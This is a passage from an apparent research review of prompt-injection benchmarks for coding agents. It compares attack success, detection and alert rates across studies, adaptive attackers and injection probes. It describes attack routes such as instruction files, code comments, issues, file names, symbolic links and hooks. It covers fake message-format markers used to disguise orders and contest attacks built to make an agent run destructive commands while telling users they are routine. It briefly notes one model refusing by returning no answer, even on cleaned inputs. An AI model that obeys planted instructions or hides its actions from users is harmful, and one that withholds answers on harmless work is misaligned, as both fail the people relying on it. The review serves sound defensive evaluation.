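In CIPR, adding security rules to ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate went from 25.5% to 22.3%, a change within the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear drop partly to alerts that came too late.

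The paper does not report how often alerts came too late, but its figures set an upper limit. When the agent ran tests, it raised an alert in 9.4% of runs, while the attack succeeded in 45.5%. Even if every alert came too late, at least 36% of runs ended in a theft with no alert. Late alerts can therefore account for at most about a fifth of the successful attacks on that task, and in most of those attacks the agent apparently noticed nothing.

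The experiment may also have been too small to show a benefit. The rules produced fewer than five extra alerts per 100 runs. If the rules work only by producing alerts, the attack success rate (ASR) would have fallen by less than five points even if every extra alert had prevented a theft. It fell by about three points, but each rate is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so these results don't show whether the extra alerts helped.

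The rules may have helped with project setup. Averaged over the four prompt styles, the alert rate rose from 31.3% to 42.5% and the attack success rate fell from 26.3% to 18.8%. But for bug fixing, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 9.6% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a general rule helps most when the agent is already inclined to inspect the file.

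Bagmar and Saraf did count warnings that came after the agent had acted. In one experiment, the project specified old versions of popular packages with published security flaws. All nine combinations of model and harness installed them in every run. Claude Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, always after installing the package. The other seven combinations never mentioned it.

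The models often had information about the flaws but did not use it in time. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused one vulnerable package before installation in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. Prompts about suspicious names and sources had no effect on whether OpenAI's models accepted vulnerable versions. General caution may therefore be hard to teach with examples of one kind of attack.

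The value of a late warning depends on the attack. A vulnerable package may do no harm until someone exploits it, which gives the user time to replace it. But if a malicious package has already sent out a secret, a warning can't undo the leak. Benchmarks would therefore be more useful if they reported how often the first alert comes before the first harmful action. This looks feasible because CIPR already records both the conversation and the requests that reach the attacker's server.

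A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Zhu and colleagues let the agent work without approval and did not test settings where a user could respond. In a harness that requires approval before each risky command, the same warning might have led a user to stop the attack, provided the agent gave it before the command and in words the user could understand.

### Failed attacks that the agent never noticed

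CodeIPI is useful here because it scores resistance, task completion and detection separately. It consists of 45 small bug-fixing tasks. In 35 of them an injection is hidden in an issue report, a code comment, a README or a configuration file, and the other ten are clean. Inspect Evals published these results in April 2026, for models that are now dated:

| Model | Attacks resisted | Tasks completed | Attacks detected |
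|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 0% |

The 2.9% for Sonnet 4.6 represents a single run. It was the only one of the 175 runs with an injection, across all five models, in which the agent pointed the injection out, even though every model had received a prompt warning about such attacks. GPT-4.1 resisted almost all the injections but pointed out none. Its users were as safe as they would have been with a more watchful model, but nobody learned that the project was poisoned.

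GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini resisted equally often, but GPT-4o mini completed fewer than half of its tasks. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore have been a failure to make progress on the task. CodeIPI's accuracy score accounts for this by requiring the agent to both complete the task and resist any attack, much like the safe-useful rate. GPT-4o scored 62.2% on this measure, and GPT-4o mini scored 40.0%.

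The small number of tasks makes finer comparisons unreliable. Only five tasks use a configuration file, so the drop from 100% resistance for Sonnet 4 to 80% for Sonnet 4.6 is a difference of one run. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the maintainers corrected the leak check five days after the results so that it would search the output of the agent's commands for the secret.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. They had six language models each disguise 471 real shell commands as steps in ordinary-looking skill files, which produced 2,826 files. Gemini CLI acted on the malicious step in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in about 73%. Agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of 5,629 runs.

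Explicit safety refusals accounted for only 15.3% of the failed attacks on Gemini CLI and 13.0% of those on Qwen Code. Usually the agent had overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without running it. In another 10.1% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent declined the step because it was unrelated to the task. This may be a useful habit to train, since an agent can keep to the user's request without recognising an attack. It would not help when the malicious step is a plausible part of the task, and by itself it doesn't warn anyone.

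A strong sandbox can also hide a model's weakness. *RepoGuardBench* separates the attacks a model attempts from those that take effect. It tests four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open-weight coding models. In matched comparisons, the model proposed the attacker's action in 0% of runs at 1.5 billion parameters, 22% at 3 billion, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. The smallest model was probably too weak to follow the injected instructions, so its 0% rate is very weak evidence that it was cautious.

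In the strict sandbox, only 2.1% of attacks took effect, mostly through instruction files that led the agent to delete tests. The sandbox judged actions by file path, and a coding agent often has good reason to change test files, so path rules could not separate harmful deletions from legitimate edits. The 2.1% may be the more relevant figure for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it is very little evidence of whether the model noticed anything. A training method that halved the number of attempts could leave the figure almost unchanged.

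In *RepoGuardBench*, injections were most dangerous in code comments and instruction files. Claude Sonnet 4 also did badly with comments in CodeIPI, where it resisted only four of ten injections, compared with all ten in READMEs. Inspect Evals suggests that text near the bug is harder to resist because agents have to read it carefully to do their task.

### Where the artifact is placed

Day and colleagues kept the attack nearly constant and moved it around. They used 100 open-source projects in ten languages, with gpt-oss-120b running in OpenCode, and planted an order to run a script. They split ASR into two factors:

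ASR = R × C

Reachability (R) is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file containing the instruction. Compliance (C) is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. In the projects with the simplest structure, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions and ran the script in 47.6% of those, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of about 44%.

In the most modular projects, which divide their code into many connected parts, the attack success rate was 26.5%. The agent opened the README nearly as often as in simpler projects, so most of the difference came from how often it followed the malicious instructions. Day and colleagues suggest modular code as a low-effort form of protection. However, they compared existing projects rather than restructuring any, and the success rate also varied by programming language, from 22% for Java to 50% for Ruby, so something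 else about the simpler projects could explain the difference.

ASR fell as the order was placed deeper in the folder tree. It was 38% when the order was in a source file two levels down and 24% at the third level, mainly because the agent opened fewer of the files there. At the fourth level compliance dropped too, and ASR fell to 8.5%. A defence that only made an agent read less would lower ASR in a similar way, and reporting R and C separately would make that clear.

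The order's position within the file also mattered, and the most effective position depended on how the order looked. When a plain order was near the top of the README, the agent obeyed it in 8% of the sessions in which it opened the file, compared with 2% when the order was near the end. Day and colleagues also tried surrounding the order with imitations of the markers that separate messages in the model's input format. The agent obeyed this disguised order 6% of the time near the top and 20% near the end, and the model's reasoning referred to the text as system instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. A benchmark that tested only the top of the file would have ranked the plain order as slightly more dangerous, even though the disguised one was ten times as effective near the end.

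Absolute rates from such studies should be interpreted cautiously, and comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. On the same ten projects, Day and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.7% in the neutral condition of their experiment with security policies, but compliance of at most 8% for either version of the order near the top of the README. The whole study also used only one model, one harness and one malicious script.

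Splitting ASR into R and C works only for attacks that the model has to read. It does not fit CIPR, where tools could execute the planted code without the model reading it. It also doesn't help when the harness loads an instruction file automatically, because R is then always 1. Training can change only which commands the agent runs in the first case, and how it judges the text in the second.

### Objects and projects missing from the tests

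These benchmarks cover quite different situations, but what they plant is mostly readable text or code.

| Work | Projects and tasks | What the researchers plant | Outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 real projects, four tasks | Code in build and test files, sometimes with a helper script | Theft, alerts, task success |
| *RepoGuardBench* | 94 repair tasks, mostly synthetic | Text in five kinds of file or message | Repairs, attempted and completed attacks |
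| Inspect Evals | 45 small bug fixes, ten of them clean | Text in four kinds of file or message | Resistance, task completion, detection, false refusals |
| Day and colleagues | 100 real projects, one request to explain the code | An order to run a script | Files opened, orders obeyed |

None of the four benchmarks includes a symbolic link whose name hides its destination. CodeIPI checks whether a deceived agent changes Git hooks, but it does not use hooks to disguise the attack. CIPR comes closer in the runs that put the command in a helper script, since the line that calls the script from the build configuration or test file does not reveal what it does. But CIPR's tables combine these runs with ones where the command is in plain view, so they do not show whether hiding the command made the agent less likely to notice it.

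In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, a build file switches the package installer to a configuration that points to the attacker's server, and the README insists that users run that build step. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten runs, while Haiku 4.5 installed the packages in all ten. Haiku had often quoted the server's address but mistaken it for the company's own infrastructure, so teaching it to open more files would not have been enough.

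In a test with symbolic links, the oracle would need to monitor the file the link points to, which may be outside the project folder. It should also record whether the agent checked the destination before writing and whether it told the user.

Benchmarks also often lack a matched set of harmless projects. CIPR has none, so an agent that raised an alarm about every repository would get a perfect alert rate. CodeIPI's ten clean tasks produced no false refusals, but an agent that wrongly refused 20% of harmless tasks would still have about a 10% chance of refusing none of the ten. *CARI* (2026) goes further by pairing each attack with a legitimate request that reaches the agent in the same way and, where possible, involves the same kind of operation.

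## What do the public collections of attacks contain?

A benchmark needs attacks, and training an agent requires many more. Researchers get them from competitions, templates they write themselves, automated search, and text that strangers have posted online. Each source favours some attacks over others. Competitors write whatever the rules reward, templates repeat the few ideas their authors had, and automated search fits its attacks to one agent. A survey of real projects finds only the attacks its method can detect.

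These biases matter little if the aim is to show that an attack can work. They matter more when someone uses a collection to compare models or to train a model that should also resist attacks nobody has collected yet.

### A competition with prizes

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

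The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents, and left four from a trial round out of the main results. Each scenario was a conversation in which an agent had already begun a user's task, with one slot where the participant could insert text. In the coding scenarios, the slot might be in a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The participant could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to get the agent to take. The model then had one turn, which could include several tool calls.

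In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply left the user unaware that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a judging model checked the reply. In one coding scenario, a planted comment had to make the agent run a destructive command and describe it to the user as routine maintenance.

The collection therefore consists mostly of attacks that succeeded without alerting the user, and it leaves out many cases where the agent took the harmful action but its reply did not conceal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about 53% of those, so attacks on it had an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%, but its replies concealed the action only 24% of the time, so it must have taken the action in about 2%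 of attempts. In about three quarters of those cases, the user had some chance of noticing, but only after the agent had acted.

The participants knew far more than the attacker in Zhu and colleagues' threat model, who can't see the user's request, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The number of attacks also overstates their variety. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person submitted all 63 versions of a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

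Attacks on coding agents succeeded least often, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for agents that use other kinds of tools. The organisers took the coding conversations from real sessions, which they suggest resembled the models' safety training data more than the simulated conversations did.

### Why contestants score worse than newcomers

To make a benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They did not require an attack to work on more than one model. Most of the attacks had succeeded against the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 344 and Opus 4.5 for only 44.

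The researchers then ran the whole set against all 13 contestants and two models that had not taken part. They kept each model's own attacks in its test, which puts the contestants at a disadvantage. Suppose that a share s of the benchmark consists of attacks that have already beaten the model under test. If these succeed again at a rate r, and all the other attacks succeed at a rate t, then:

ASR = s × r + (1 − s) × t

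A newcomer has s = 0, so its attack success rate (ASR) is t. For a contestant, r is normally higher than t because those attacks have succeeded against it before. The contestant therefore has a higher ASR than an equally robust newcomer.

For Opus 4.5, s was 1.6%, r was at least 50%, and the ASR on the benchmark was 2.5%. Its own 44 attacks therefore accounted for about a third or more of the successes, and t was at most about 1.7%. The participants may also have raised t for the contestants by adapting attacks that worked on one model to the others.

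This effect doesn't explain every difference. Gemini 3 Pro, a newcomer, had an ASR of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks succeeded against it again, about 37% of the remaining attacks must have succeeded too, so Gemini 3 Pro does seem to be more robust.

The mix of attacks also affects the scores. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5, while the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Much of the benchmark is too easy to test a strong model.

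Gray Swan published the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any proprietary model, so a low score on those 95 is very weak evidence about a commercial agent's security. The AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. If a company trained on the attacks it received, its next model's score on the benchmark would partly reflect familiarity with them.

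### Attacks fitted to one agent

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built TrojanBench, a set of 384 poisoned repositories. They started from 136 open-source projects and gave four coding agents ordinary tasks in them. A program then searched for a poisoned version of the project that would make the agent steal data, delete files, alter security-sensitive values or install a backdoor. It succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, and only those went into the benchmark.

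Every repository in the set therefore contained an attack that had already succeeded against one of the four agents, which biases the published success rates. In Claude Code, the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 45.3% of the repositories and against Claude Sonnet 5 in 30.5%. But the search had tailored 88 of the repositories to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The rates imply that each model failed on 86 (29%) of the other 296, so the gap between the two models came entirely from the choice of repositories.

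As in the Gray Swan contest, attacks that had worked against a robust target transferred better to other targets. Data theft attacks fitted to Claude Code worked 78.6% of the time on the other three agents, while those fitted to the other agents worked 32.3% of the time on Claude Code.

The model mattered more than the harness. Changing the model inside one harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9. This is encouraging for training, which can change only the model. However, Bagmar and Saraf found much larger differences between harnesses in individual scenarios.

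Yang, Hou and colleagues have kept the poisoned repositories and the search program out of their public release to prevent misuse, and they plan to offer the benchmark under controlled access. This is sensible, but it means few people can check the results or train on the benchmark.

### What people have actually posted on GitHub

Contests and searches show which attacks can work. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for the attacks people try. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, plus the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories. They covered every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026, but for comments and earlier months they relied on an archive that holds only part of GitHub's activity.

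The researchers looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives when it reads the raw version. Nearly all of this text was in HTML comments. An earlier trial using keywords mostly found people discussing prompt injection, and 116 of its 123 candidates were false alarms.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models in sequence narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of those, the text came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, so the person who opened the item had not written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, which they sorted by who would be harmed if an agent obeyed the text.

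| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share | Authors with ties to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | 94% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% | 84% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% | 86% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | 30%, mostly one account |

One in 3.3 million items was an attack. All but four attacks were in issues, which anyone can open and which a project's triage agent (an agent that sorts new reports) may read within minutes. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, and eight tried to dictate its verdict on an issue or a change. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields,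 and so had evidently studied the project's set-up.

Owners posted 13 of the attacks in their own repositories. Eleven of these were copies of one issue that a single account posted as bait for the agents of anyone who came to help. Outsiders appear to have written the other 30. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years when they posted, and six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour, so some of the attackers may have been seeking bug bounties. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

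Hidden instructions are therefore a poor sign of an attack. An agent that treated all 2,281 texts as malicious would have been wrong 98% of the time. The second language model did hardly better, as only 32 of the 1,019 items it labelled as attacks were real. Nakibly and Babo released all their findings, and the harmless texts among them could supply some of the legitimate counterparts that most benchmarks lack.

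The real attacks were also fairly weak. The researchers tested all 43 on five recent models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed eight fully or partly, and the other four models followed none. On TrojanBench, attacks on Luna succeeded 57 to 65% of the time on average, depending on the harness. The set-ups differ, but a determined attacker could still easily compromise a model that resists every attack in the GitHub sample.

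Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes resisted attacks in a way that would annoy users, by returning no answer. It did this in 22 of the 43 runs, and in six runs it did so even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

The count of 43 is a lower bound because the survey left out instructions in plain view and did not examine code, commit messages or instruction files. It found no attacks in the READMEs of 250,000 newly created repositories, which suggests that attackers prefer to post on other people's projects.

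### Researchers' own templates

The best-known early work on instruction files is *"Your AI, My Shell"* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to Nakibly and Babo, it showed that poisoned rule files (instruction files for AI code editors), project templates and tool servers could hijack these editors with success rates of up to 84%. This figure is a maximum from an older generation of products, so it is mainly of historical interest, but the paper did establish that a file meant to help an agent could reliably misdirect it.

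*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) contains malicious issues. In tests of Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 66.5% of the issues got past all the defences. Almost all of the rejections came from the models rather than the harnesses.

Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, notes that the benchmark's 696 malicious issues all derive from six real issues in two Python projects. The researchers combined these with four goals and six formats, such as a comment, a PDF or a linked website, and then varied the details. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench*, a blog post about the study, reports that changing the language, capitalisation or position of the text did not change the outcome. If so, many of the 696 issues nearly repeat the same test, and the set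 is much less varied than its size suggests.

The attacker's goal made a large difference. Daniel Vaughan gives these success rates:

| What the issue asks the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install the attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the project's rules for agents | 84.7% |
| Add a script that will run again later, for example as a Git hook | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

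The agents refused more often when the request looked less like ordinary development work. Issues often ask for a new package, and the user had told the agent to deal with the issue, so its text had some authority that a stray README comment would lack. In 17% of the blocked runs, the model declined because it did not trust the source of the instruction, and the rest were explicit refusals. A model trained on such a set could learn to refuse dangerous-looking requests without learning to check who wrote them.

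### Routes into eight agents

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) mapped how an attacker's text could reach eight coding agents, whose names they withheld. They combined the weaknesses they found into complete attacks that let them run arbitrary commands through five of the agents and steal data from anywhere on the machine through four, without the user's approval.

| Route | Agents exposed | Conditions |
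|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 8 | Only one agent showed the user the text |
| Contents of other files | 8 | In five, the agent first had to call a tool to read the file |
| Directory listing | 8 | In five, the agent first had to request the listing |
| Descriptions of outside tools | 8 | The user had to connect the tool server |
| Web search, web pages or a browser | 7 | The agent had to retrieve the page |
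| Git issues and pull requests | 2 | The agent needed a built-in tool for them |
| Saved memory | 1 | The memory file had to be inside the project |

The directory listing is the least obvious of these routes. An attacker can write an instruction into a file's name, and the instruction reaches the model with the list of files, even if nobody opens the file. Three of the agents included such a list in every prompt. The list also covers any outside module that the project includes, so the attacker doesn't need control of the main project.

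Lee and colleagues also tested how the agents' file tools handled symbolic links. Of the seven agents with file tools, all but one mishandled links that led outside the project. The following year, Wiz reported the same kind of weakness in six assistants.

*Takedown* surveys weaknesses but gives no success rates over repeated runs and no set of test cases for comparing models. It shows that an attack is possible, but not how often a model would notice an odd file name or link destination.

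### How much of this concerns the file system?

The next table compares these works with the benchmarks from the previous section. "Yes" means a work places attacks in that kind of carrier or examines it as a route for attacks. "Target" means an attack placed elsewhere is meant to make the agent change that carrier. The table leaves out READMEs and ordinary source code.

| Work | Instruction file | Code comment | Issue or pull request | Directory listing | Link | Hook | Tool or build configuration |
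|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Yang, Hou and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Possible | Possible |
| Nakibly and Babo | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Target | Yes | Yes | – | – | Target | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
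| Inspect Evals | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Target | Yes |
| Day and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| *RepoGuardBench* | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Six of the ten works cover code comments and six cover issues or pull requests. Only *Takedown* covers directory listings or links, and none of the collections described here centres on links or hooks. Hooks appear mainly as something a deceived agent might create. TrojanBench's search could also place code in hooks and configuration files, but its main results group attacks by the harm they do, so they don't show how agents handle hooks.

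Collection methods partly explain this gap. A contest participant can fill a slot with text but can't replace a file with a file-system link. The Gray Swan conversations also begin after the agent has received the planted text, so they can't show whether the agent would have checked the file before opening it. A survey of issues and READMEs will find no file-system links or hooks because neither can exist there. Text is also easy to copy from one test to another, while a misleading link needs a real file system and something valuable to point to.

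The public evidence on attacks that use links and hooks still consists mostly of single demonstrations, such as those by Wiz and Manifold. Training an agent on the collections would give it plenty of practice in ignoring planted instructions, but almost none in checking where a file links to or what else a routine command will run.

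## Do good scores hold against an attacker that adapts?

The collections in the previous section are fixed, so every model faces the same attacks in the same words. A real attacker can be adaptive, changing its attempts according to how the target responds. Some models that resist nearly every attack in a fixed set do badly against an adaptive attacker.

### Why a fixed set can overstate safety

In a static test, researchers choose m attacks in advance and run each of them on the model. If attack a succeeds with probability s(a), the expected score is the average over the set:

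Static ASR = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₘ)) / m

An adaptive attacker plants an injection, observes what the agent does, revises the text and tries again. If the attacker is itself a model, its developers can train it with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. With enough attempts, its success rate approaches that of the best attack it can find:

Adaptive ASR ≈ the largest s(a) among the attacks within its reach

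These two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose 999 attacks in a set of 1,000 always fail and one always works. The static score is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the working attack can use it every time. Fixed sets also become less informative once developers train on the published attacks.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient-based optimisation and human testers. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. In another experiment, template attacks failed against a model fine-tuned to resist injection, but a learned attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time.

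*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ready-made disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after a refusal. The attacker in that study is the user, so the rates don't measure how often attacks through poisoned repositories would succeed.

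### Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's abilities and risks, covers both static and adaptive tests. Anthropic released the model's successor in November and announced it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The static test was an updated Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks from the company's competitions in 37 scenarios. Anthropic gives results only for models that did not take part in those competitions, which avoids the disadvantage that participating models would have. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of any model in the comparison. Its ASR was 0.1% when attackers had one attempt and 1.0% when they had 15. In the coding scenarios, the ASR at 15 attempts was 0.3%. The whole result for Fable 5.1 rests on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

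For the adaptive test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed using search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic also reports results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

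The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
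| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% (29) | 84.94% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% (4) | 40.30% (40) |

The gap between the static and adaptive results is wider than it looks, because the 0.3% on the fixed coding attacks is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, while the adaptive results of 9.26% and 56.87% are rates per attempt. If the 15 attempts were independent, 0.3% would correspond to about 0.02% per attempt.

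The ranking of the models also depends on the attacker. Opus 5 was much more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the original Shade but much less resistant to the stronger one. Fable 5.1 also did better on the fixed set than Opus 5 (4.8% over 15 attempts) and Fable 5 (6.5%).

In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three months later, the stronger Shade succeeded against Fable 5 in all 40 scenarios.

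### Which model was under attack?

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe a different model. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests involving dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic left this fallback on during the tests because its customers experience it too.

An injection that tries to make a coding agent steal data or run a malicious command can look a lot like a request for help with hacking. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The ASR on those was 9.77%. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The two groups together give the published figure, apart from rounding:

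0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%

With the stronger Shade, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have succeeded about 89% of the time to produce the overall success rate of 56.87%.

Opus 4.8 therefore provides a better comparison of static and adaptive testing than Fable 5.1 does. When it stood in for Fable 5.1 on the fixed Gray Swan attacks, it failed once in 1,653 runs (0.06%). Its failure rate rose to 9.77% against the original Shade and to about 89% against the stronger version. Part of the increase may be because Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models, which would make it better suited to attacking Opus 4.8.

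The two zeros are not enough to show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That gives an upper limit of 0.8% for 369 requests and 0.1% for 2,826. These limits assume that the requests were a random sample, but a classifier picked them. The most openly malicious injections probably went to Opus 4.8, and the ones left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

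Some evidence suggests that the classifier's choices matter. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the original Shade test. The overall success rate against Opus 5 was at most 3.61%, so attacks on the fallback can't have succeeded more than about 6% of the time. That is well below the 9.77% in Fable 5.1's test, though the same model was answering. The difference probably comes from which requests reached it.

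Other tests in the card show that attacks on Fable 5.1 itself can work. On the fixed Gray Swan set, four attacks succeeded in the 5,471 runs that it answered without a fallback. In a test of agents that use a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, eight of them without a fallback. Testers wrote the browser attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models.

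The fallback also makes comparisons with older cards unreliable. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the June card, adaptive coding attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests. The fallback explains part of the rise, and Fable 5 had not become more vulnerable. But if the fallback were the only cause, the rate should have been close to the 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Either the attacker, the scenarios or the way of counting must also have changed, or the classifier must have passed unusually effective attacks to Opus 4.8.

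Sonnet 5's results don't have this problem, at least with the original Shade, because no fallback model answered any of its requests. With thinking enabled, the attack success rate against it rose from 0.3% to 19.47% when Gray Swan strengthened the attacker. A developer who had seen only the first result could reasonably have thought that injection in coding was nearly solved for that model.

Anthropic also corrects an error in its earlier cards. A change in the default settings had left thinking switched on in runs of Claude 5 models that Gray Swan labelled "without thinking", so the older comparisons between the two settings are best ignored. The new tables use the right settings. With the stronger Shade, thinking halved the success rate against Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it against Opus 5, so the old scores can't be corrected by adjusting them all up or down.

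The fallback makes it hard to tell how much training helped. A new version of a model might score better because training improved it, or because a classifier sent fewer requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the fallback accounts for almost all of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 against the stronger Shade. To isolate the effect of training, an evaluator would have to switch the fallback off or report results separately for each model that answered.

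### Injection probes

Anthropic has another line of defence, which it calls prompt injection probes. A probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic ran both versions of Shade with and without the probes. These are the results for the stronger version:

| Model | ASR without probes | ASR with probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
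| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 84.94% | 17.00% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% |

The probes helped the weaker performers most and did little for Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't discuss this difference, but one possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resisted the kinds of attack a probe can recognise, so the attacks that got past the model tended to get past the probe too. If so, training and probes stop some of the same attacks, and a developer can't estimate their combined effect by multiplying the two failure rates.

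With the original Shade, the probes lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. For Sonnet 5 without thinking, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts, which is almost certainly noise.

The stronger Shade found at least one successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on, and in 38 without them. The probes made attacks succeed less often but hardly reduced the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker could eventually succeed.

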